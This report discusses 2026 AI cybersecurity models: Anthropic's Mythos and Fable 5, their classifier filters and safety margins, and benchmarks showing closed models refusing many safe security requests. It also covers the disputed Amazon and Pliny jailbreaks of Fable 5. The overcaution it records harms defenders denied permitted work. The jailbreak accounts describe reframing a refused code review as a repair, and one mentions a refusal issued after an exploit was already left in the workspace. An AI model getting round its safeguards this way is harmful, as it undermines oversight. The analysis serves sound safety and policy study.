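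This supports the view that recognising a flaw in a supplied extract is much easier than finding it, but it does not show that older models could never have found these flaws. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, spread over many files. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would fail eight times in a row about 92% of the time, but in 300 runs it would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its experiment cannot measure the gap between the models.

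Fort answered with a more demanding test in *System Over Model*, which presents a simple program that has a cheap model write a security briefing on each file, search the file for flaws and then review its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the smaller gpt-oss model found the flaw in two of three runs and the larger one in all three. Neither flagged the repaired version in any run. AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, to scan the entire FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and people using coding assistants examined the top 30 to 40. Some were real flaws that nobody had reported, including a memory error about 26 years old. All the scans and experiments cost under $100.

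The new finds are better evidence than the reproduction because nobody knew beforehand where to look. They show that cheap models can discover real flaws in a large codebase if people build a good system around them and check the results. AISLE reproduced the discovery of the famous FreeBSD flaw only on the file known to contain it, so neither the reproduction nor the new finds show that such a system would have picked that flaw out from among the false alarms. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with such a system.

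In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models missed the famous flaw on the first attempt, although repeated runs on the right file or finding usually caught it. False alarms were the larger problem. One model's scan produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Adding a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five. When given a correct report of the famous flaw, this step kept it in all five runs.

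AISLE was therefore partly right. Finding flaws was less exclusive to Mythos Preview than the publicity suggested, and the surrounding system mattered a great deal. But Fort did not let the small models run code or build a working exploit, and he accepts that building one may depend more on the most advanced models. The forum essay reports a large gap in exploit building. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, did so with one or two. The two models were much closer on general hacking tasks. The reproductions therefore weaken the case for withholding a tool that finds flaws but hardly affect Anthropic's stated concern about exploits.

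### Disclosure or advertising

Most of the claims about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, so how much to trust them depends partly on its motives. Several facts suggest that its disclosure was sincere. Anthropic restricted sales of its most capable model, although its own policy did not forbid selling it to everyone. It paid experts to check findings and published failures along with successes. It also published hashes of evidence it promised to release later, which risked embarrassment if that evidence never appeared. Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser, and UK AISI confirmed a clear improvement over earlier models.

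The case that the announcement was advertising is also good. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is an effective way to advertise its power. The launch partners included some of the world's largest buyers of software and computing, and after the credits ran out they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic much less than that, because they were for its own product. Outsiders could not check most of the claims at first. Anthropic also argued in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would benefit Anthropic.

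Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, which fits both readings because OpenAI may have seen the same danger or the same commercial opportunity. Many of the critics had interests too. AISLE and Semgrep sell competing tools. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos "marketing hype", and the forum essay notes that he advises AISLE.

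A company can profit from an honest warning, so a profit motive alone is weak evidence against the warning. The motive matters most for claims that nobody else can check. Confirmed flaws, public patches and UK AISI's results would be equally strong evidence even if the announcement had been pure marketing. But in April, readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's word that the model could find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", so that claim deserved less confidence until the details came out.

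Others can also use a company's warning for a different purpose later. US officials used Mythos as the bar for intervening against other models, although "Mythos-level" could mean finding flaws, building exploits or taking over a simulated network. Which models reach the bar depends on the meaning chosen, because cheap models had come much closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws than at building exploits. Others could also cite Anthropic's statements about safeguards against it. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, and had to persuade others that the safeguards were now good enough.

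## Claude Fable 5's filters: sorting security requests that serve attack and defence

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic still called it a major challenge to make safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level models. It released such a model to the public on 9 June.

Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations already in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those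 sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic's tests suggested that the filters were hard to bypass. In one, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, according to SC Media, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. A public reward scheme drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. None of these tests measured precision, which depends on how well the filters separate requests that mainly help attackers from those that mainly help defenders.

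### Four classes of request

After Fable 5 returned from its June shutdown, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power supply | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block everything |
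| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; penetration testing (an agreed attempt to break into a system) | Professionals do this daily, but only their identity and authorisation distinguish it from an attack | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | People use these skills more for defence than for attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
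| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after a break-in | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Requests on the same topic can fall into different classes. Working out what a piece of malware does is benign, while debugging it is prohibited. Both tasks involve reading the same code, but debugging also gives the user malware that works better.

The classes also depend on more than whether defenders need the skill. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some prohibited activities, such as evading detection software, but blocks them because they can do great harm and appear often in real attacks. The classes are best understood as estimates of what would happen if Fable 5 helped everyone who made a certain kind of request.

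### The rule for finding vulnerabilities

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it treated looking for vulnerabilities as an everyday dual-use activity. For Fable 5, it split this activity between two classes. The classifiers should block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Finding other flaws counts as low-risk.

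If many public models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little from Fable 5, while the software's maintainer gets another chance to fix it. This applies the marginal-risk argument to single requests. Anthropic adds that security specialists and the US government have long believed finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It does not extend this reasoning to exploits. Attackers can sometimes build those from a public report or a patch, so the classifiers should block automatic exploit generation altogether.

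The rule is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. Suppose two developers each ask Fable 5 to check a file for security problems. Any model would notice the flaw in one file, but only Fable 5 could find the flaw in the other. The requests are worded identically, so a classifier would have to judge the difficulty from the code or from Fable 5's answer. The classifiers examine answers, but Anthropic does not explain how a smaller model would recognise a flaw that other models would have missed.

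The rule's result also depends on how the other models are tested. In Semgrep's whole-file test, no model fully identified the FreeBSD flaw, while AISLE's program usually found it with a small gpt-oss model. The same flaw could therefore count as high-uplift or low-risk, depending on which experiment sets the baseline. The baseline also rises with each new public model, so the rule permits more over time even if nobody rewrites it.

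Anthropic later relaxed the rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. The safeguards still redirect requests for penetration testing and for scanning finished programs without their source code. The scanning restriction probably hinders defenders less than a ban on all scanning would, since the people who maintain a program usually have its source code.

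### The safety margin

Even with clear classes, a classifier will sometimes mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company allows for these errors with a safety margin. If requests are ordered from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful, a classifier that started blocking exactly where the ambiguous requests begin would let through any worrying request that it placed slightly too close to the benign end. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably benign. The safety margin is the range between these two points, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

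In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. The wider margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones, roughly 440 for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be justified if the nine requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

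The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger. Anthropic is worried about requests above 60 but blocks everything above 30. Someone finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 20. A request that should have scored 45 now scores 25 and gets an answer, but one that should have scored 85 still scores 65, so the classifier blocks it. The user has got past the filter and obtained only something that Anthropic considered probably harmless. If blocking had started at 60, the same trick would have unblocked worrying requests with true scores of up to 80. (Real jailbreaks do not lower every score equally.)

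Anthropic calls a bypass a minor jailbreak if it reaches only into the margin, and it classified the one that Amazon researchers reported in June as minor. A bypass that reaches clearly harmful behaviour is more serious because the answer itself can help an attacker. A minor jailbreak is still evidence of a weakness, and someone may be able to extend the jailbreak.

The developer also decides where the margin ends, and Anthropic's two accounts differ on this. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and ambiguous requests lie beyond the margin. The later list classes finding ordinary vulnerabilities as low-risk, and Anthropic says the low-risk class overlaps considerably with the margin. So whether a jailbreak that produces a list of flaws counts as minor can depend on the account used and how hard the flaws were to find.

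### The cost to defenders

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it can understate how often the filters interrupt those who do. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the filters interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would still be under 5%. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower.

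Security practitioners had complained about Claude's filters before Fable 5. In April Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4.7 that block high-risk security requests in real time. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code itself and receiving a notice that the request violated Anthropic's policy.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that such refusals do the most damage during an emergency. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the July break-in at Hugging Face as the main example. The company's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed the response. Hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could switch so quickly. Attackers, meanwhile, can choose a model that does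 not refuse. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders accept restrictions without getting better results. That may be true for explaining malware, but it is less convincing for the most advanced attacks, since UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest closed models. A filter on Fable 5 can therefore keep some advanced abilities from attackers, even if they can get ordinary ones elsewhere.

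Anthropic accepted the false alarms so it could release the model's other abilities widely and soon. The alternative, in its view, was to keep the whole model restricted, which would have denied it to programmers and researchers with no interest in hacking. This is a good reason for a wide margin at launch, but it means that defenders face most of the false alarms while other customers get most of the benefit. Switching to Opus 4.8 helps defenders less than it might seem to, because that model has its own cyber filters.

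The filters at first flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, because of a classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July. They later flagged fewer. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from allowing vulnerability finding, so it reflects a more permissive rule as well as a more accurate classifier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

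### Measuring where models draw the line

A test of precision has to include both requests that a model should answer and requests that it should refuse. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is one such test, built from 430 pieces of vulnerable software, mostly with publicly known flaws. Each task has three phases. In the analysis phase, the model has to find and explain a flaw. It then receives a description of the flaw and has to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Finally, it has to build a working exploit.

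Saebo and colleagues count analysis as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept lie between these, because some merely crash a program while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work left for an attacker. In an experiment that supported the scale, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built a working exploit in 26 of 27 tasks when given a level 4 proof of concept, compared with 15 without it. The main analysis treats levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The experts disagreed about which side of that line a proof of concept belonged on in 18% of comparisons.

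The study covered two Claude Opus models, five OpenAI models and three open-weight models, but not Fable. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including every harmless proof of concept.

To combine the two kinds of error, Saebo and colleagues add the share of safe requests answered to the share of risky requests refused, and subtract 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. A rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else would score 0.733, even though it ignores how dangerous a particular proof of concept is. Opus 4.8 even refused requests involving less dangerous proofs of concept more often (93%) than those involving more dangerous ones (76%).

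The developers' outer filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the results mostly reflect those filters rather than the models' own judgement. In 12 cases, the refusal came only after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace.

The open-weight models almost never refused. They completed 59 to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically, so an attacker could get much of this help without a jailbreak.

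The study may overstate how obstructive the closed models are in practice, because it counts a switch to a weaker model as a refusal, although the user might still get a useful answer, and because each model attempted each phase only once. On the other hand, it treats every exploit request as one that a model should refuse, so it does not measure how much refusals hinder penetration testers. Saebo and colleagues also define danger differently from Anthropic. They judge an answer by how much work remains after it, while Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities depends on whether other models could have given the same answer. An exploit for an old, well-known flaw can be highly dangerous by the study's standard but add little by Anthropic's.

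The data company Scale AI tests mainly for the opposite error, harmful answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a method that scores the request and the answer separately. Graders judge the request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look sinister. They then judge the answer by what the user would still have to do to carry out an attack. An explanation leaves the user with code to write and a victim to choose, whereas finished code only needs to be pointed at someone. The two scores together determine the severity, so a working attack scanner is a medium-level failure if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim.

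In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, and another AI model judged the answers. The worst performer, an open-weight model, answered 44% of the prompts with content that was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so these rates alone don't show whether a filter is well judged. Oathout and colleagues recognise this problem and also test one topic in four wordings, to check that a model's caution increases with the risk. The 1,849 prompts were single messages, whereas real attackers often spread a job over many.

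### Intent and verified access

A request's wording can reveal intent if the user names a victim or admits to a crime. Otherwise, it mostly shows what the answer could be used for. If a hospital's security tester and an extortionist send the same request for an exploit, a filter based only on the text must allow both or block both, however accurate it is.

Users can explain why they are making a request, but they can easily lie. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign posed as security testers, and Scale AI's graders disregard such claims when they score a request. Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of explanations by adding one of four introductions to 50 tasks. The introductions presented the user as a student, a member of the software's own security team, an authorised penetration tester or someone running a benchmark.

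Three of the five models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused between 20.8% and 50.6% of risky requests, depending on the introduction, down from 54.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered fewer safe ones, between 37.0% and 50.7%, down from 53.4%. Honest defenders who explained their work to Opus 5.5 were therefore slightly worse off on this small sample, while people who lied about their work could get more help from GPT-5.6 Terra.

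Verified access replaces the user's claim with evidence that is harder to fake. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that approved security professionals could use Mythos-class models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply with government-issued identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
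- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or accreditation. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers the testing of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time.

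Mass destruction of data, extortion and attacks that disable online services remain forbidden in every tier. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance for fewer filters.

Verification helps most with the high-risk class, where Anthropic says that identity and authorisation distinguish legitimate requests from misuse. But proof of identity is only indirect evidence of intent. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws might have looked like a legitimate researcher. Attackers can also steal an approved user's credentials, just as the French-speaking activist stole ordinary customers' keys. Anthropic therefore requires participants to replace their keys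 at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in the basic tier.

Another approach gives people the results of the model's work without access to the model, which avoids the need to judge their intent. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. This suits maintainers well but is less useful to someone investigating a break-in as it happens, who cannot know in advance which questions will matter.

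Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a different concern, that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. OpenAI runs a similar programme, so a security firm that one company rejects may be able to turn to the other. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

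## The Amazon report on Fable 5: a disputed jailbreak as evidence

Two days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity filters. The finding led to the order that took the model offline on 12 June. People agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether the finding was a sign of danger.

### What Amazon's researchers did

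Amazon has not published the report. In June it would not confirm that it had tested Fable 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Outsiders know about the report from Anthropic, from press reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources, and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed it.

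Moussouris gives the fullest description of the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers assembled open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the job as a repair, Fable 5 did it. After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

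Anthropic's account changed during June. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This result is more sensitive because an attacker can sometimes develop such a proof of concept into a working attack. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that this ability seemed to be what had alarmed the White House.

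It is unclear how much of the demonstration was the model's work. Anthropic says the model produced the code. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers got test scripts, which people could turn into proofs of concept in several stages. Both descriptions may be accurate if they refer to different flaws. The difference matters because a model that writes the demonstration unaided helps an attacker more than a model whose output a specialist still has to finish.

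Some press accounts made the finding sound worse. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that pose a national security threat. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so any answer Fable 5 gives without switching to Opus 4.8 comes from the model behind Mythos, however harmless the request. The important question is whether the researchers reached the skills that set Mythos apart. Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security flaw, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. In a Wall Street Journal quote repeated by The AI Daily Brief, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise judged the output "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

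### The comparison with other models

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it. They were Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and five of Anthropic's own models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

This is good evidence that Fable 5 provided little or no uplift on these targets. An attacker could have got the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7, which no American order could have taken away. Even a perfect filter on Fable 5 might have made no difference here, because it would have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws unless its own filters blocked the request.

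The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, and it published no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts. A model that reproduces an exploit once in twenty tries is much less useful than one that does so every time, but both could count as having reproduced it. The experiments by AISLE and Semgrep on a single FreeBSD flaw had shown how much such results depend on the amount of code and the hints a model receives. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same argument on the day of the order, but US officials continued to maintain that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

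A more basic limitation is that the targets were easy. A test that every model passes cannot show which model is best, just as Anthropic learned almost nothing from a virology exam that its previous model had already mastered. The planted flaws had an advantage over the known ones because models could not have read about them during training. But a flaw planted for a test may well be easier to notice than one that has survived years of review.

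Tests on harder targets would have been informative, because the models differ greatly on them. In pre-release tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore greatly reduced what users could do. Amazon's results do not show how much of the lost capability its technique would have restored.

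Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the bypass gives access to everything Mythos 5 can do. On an easy flaw, a complete bypass would succeed 98% of the time and a limited one 95% of the time, so a success would raise the analyst's estimate only to 10.3%. On a hard flaw, a complete bypass might succeed 60% of the time and a limited one 5%, so a success would raise the estimate to 57% and a failure would lower it to about 4.5%. As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon's successes were all on easy flaws, so they should barely have changed the analyst's estimate.

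### A breached barrier or ordinary repair work

People who thought the finding serious mostly focused on the jailbreak rather than the flaws themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, described Fable 5's guardrails as what separated a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the administration's reasoning that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

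The blogger thezvi rejects this argument but illustrates it with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. Its keepers should worry about the cage, whatever happened to the flowers. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi accepts that this is often the right way to think about AI safety, where waiting for the first real injury can be very dangerous.

Several details of the Amazon case support the keepers. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when it was described differently, which suggests that its filters reacted more to the wording than to the result. Anthropic told officials, apparently as reassurance, that the technique was relatively simple, but more people will discover a simple technique. Amazon reported what it found, whereas a spy or a criminal would have kept quiet and tried to get further. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that no company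 had strong enough safeguards for models of this class, so officials could reasonably ask it to demonstrate that the gap in its own safeguards was small.

Amazon also had little reason to invent a problem, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and a damaging report ran against its financial interests. This makes it more likely that the warning was sincere, but it does not show how dangerous the output was. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important purpose of the guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Work on flaws that eight other models could exploit, or that a researcher had planted the same week, does not obviously count as such research, and Herzog did not claim that it did.

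Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argues that programmers need to be able to ask a model to fix the flaws in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. Without the tests, a maintainer may publish a fix that leaves the hole open. A model also has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a filter that allows the fix also lets the user learn where the flaw was. Moussouris calls this cycle "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". On this view, Fable 5 made a mistake by refusing the review and corrected it by agreeing to the repair.

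Anthropic's four classes of request are mostly consistent with Moussouris's view, since they treat simple repairs as benign. But Anthropic intends to block exploit generation, so the one exploit demonstration may belong in a different class from the repairs. The public accounts don't show whether Fable 5 produced a harmless crash or a nearly finished attack. Anthropic published the list of classes after the dispute began, so it is weak evidence of what the filters were originally supposed to do.

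Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The prediction was half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic does not say how often the classifier stops people who ask for the same result in another way. The company later moved towards Moussouris's position. It kept Fable 5's safeguards for Claude Opus 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to work on vulnerabilities in source code, and it relaxed the same rule for Fable 5.1.

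Within days, thezvi proposed an experiment that could have largely settled the argument. The tester would choose valuable, real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better than the others, the bypass would have released only ordinary skills. A much better result would have shown that the officials were right about the safeguards, even though Amazon's own demonstration was harmless.

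The test would need many flaws and repeated attempts, since a single failure could be bad luck. It would also need secrecy, but suitable flaws were available, because most of the serious ones that Anthropic had reported by late May were still unpatched. Anthropic's account of 30 June describes no such experiment. Anthropic does state there that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is a fair summary of what Amazon obtained but does not rule out that someone could have obtained more. On the public evidence, the bear argument was a good reason to run this test urgently, but a much weaker reason to assume that it would have gone badly.

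### The open letter

Stamos, by then at the security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift its restrictions. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, and SC Media soon counted 126. Those signatories included at least 26 current or former heads of security, 21 chief executives and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency.

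The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". They said that security teams already did this kind of code review with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi, and that reviewing code for security is not an offensive capability. They also thought that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools from defenders would do little to slow attackers.

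The signatories' argument is consistent with Anthropic's comparison on code review, but it is too broad when applied to Mythos. Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". The signatories did not need the broader claim, because Amazon had not shown Fable 5 building that kind of attack.

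Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said that the letter's statements contradicted one another and that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the government's order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. The letter's claims conflict because defenders would lose little without Fable 5 if other models were just as good. A weaker version of the argument could survive this objection, since Fable 5 might be noticeably better at everyday repair work, which helps defenders, without giving attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

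Moussouris, one of the 126 signatories, wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The other signatures therefore add almost nothing to her description of what the report contained. Their number is some evidence that defenders rely on AI models to find and repair flaws, because on that point the signatories were describing their own daily work.

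Much of the public case therefore rests on one reader of the report, Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose. Moussouris has helped design vulnerability-reporting programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris says that Anthropic was not paying for the assessment. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials regarded the choice of expert as partisan. That may explain why they gave the assessment little weight, but it does not show that the assessment was inaccurate, and thezvi had seen nobody argue that Moussouris had misdescribed the report. An assessment by a second reader, chosen by Amazon or the government, would have been stronger evidence than another hundred signatures.

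### Screenshots and counts

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also announced a bypass, claiming on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents together. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

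In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to drop its refusals, a known weakness of language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent use had found no one getting truly dangerous content past its safeguards. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk.

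A screenshot can prove little because it does not show how many attempts failed, what the user typed earlier, or whether a search engine would have returned the same text. With Fable 5, it may not show which model answered, since the system routes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The posts were a reasonable lead for Anthropic's investigators, but an outsider could not use them to estimate risk.

Anthropic's answer has a similar defect. Only the company could match the screenshots to its records, and it did not say which answers came from another model or how it knew. Its review of recent use would also tend to miss any dangerous use that its monitoring had not recognised. The technical point about classifiers is easier to accept because it follows from Anthropic's description of the system, in which a separate program checks the model's answers and keeps running even if a user persuades the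 model to cooperate.

In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) describes how 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report weaknesses in AI systems, tests its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Of these jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall treats the Fable 5 figure as a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the testing.

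The trend is encouraging, and the method is much better than collecting screenshots because it applies the same catalogue to every model. But Hall does not say what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked, and a single jailbreak that produced a working exploit would matter more than 11 that produced only rude jokes. It is also unclear how many of the 11 involved cybersecurity. Hall attributes the government's order to Pliny's posts, while Anthropic and most press accounts point to Amazon.

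### When an answer counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic replied to Pliny that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Many people use the word more loosely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Amazon's technique was a narrow jailbreak if the term covers any way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, since Fable 5 first declined the work and then did it. Moussouris and thezvi deny that it was a jailbreak at all, because they think the safeguards should never have covered that work. Anthropic at first spoke of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and, according to Axios, told officials that the technique revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, but by 30 June it was calling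 the technique a minor method of bypassing the safeguards.

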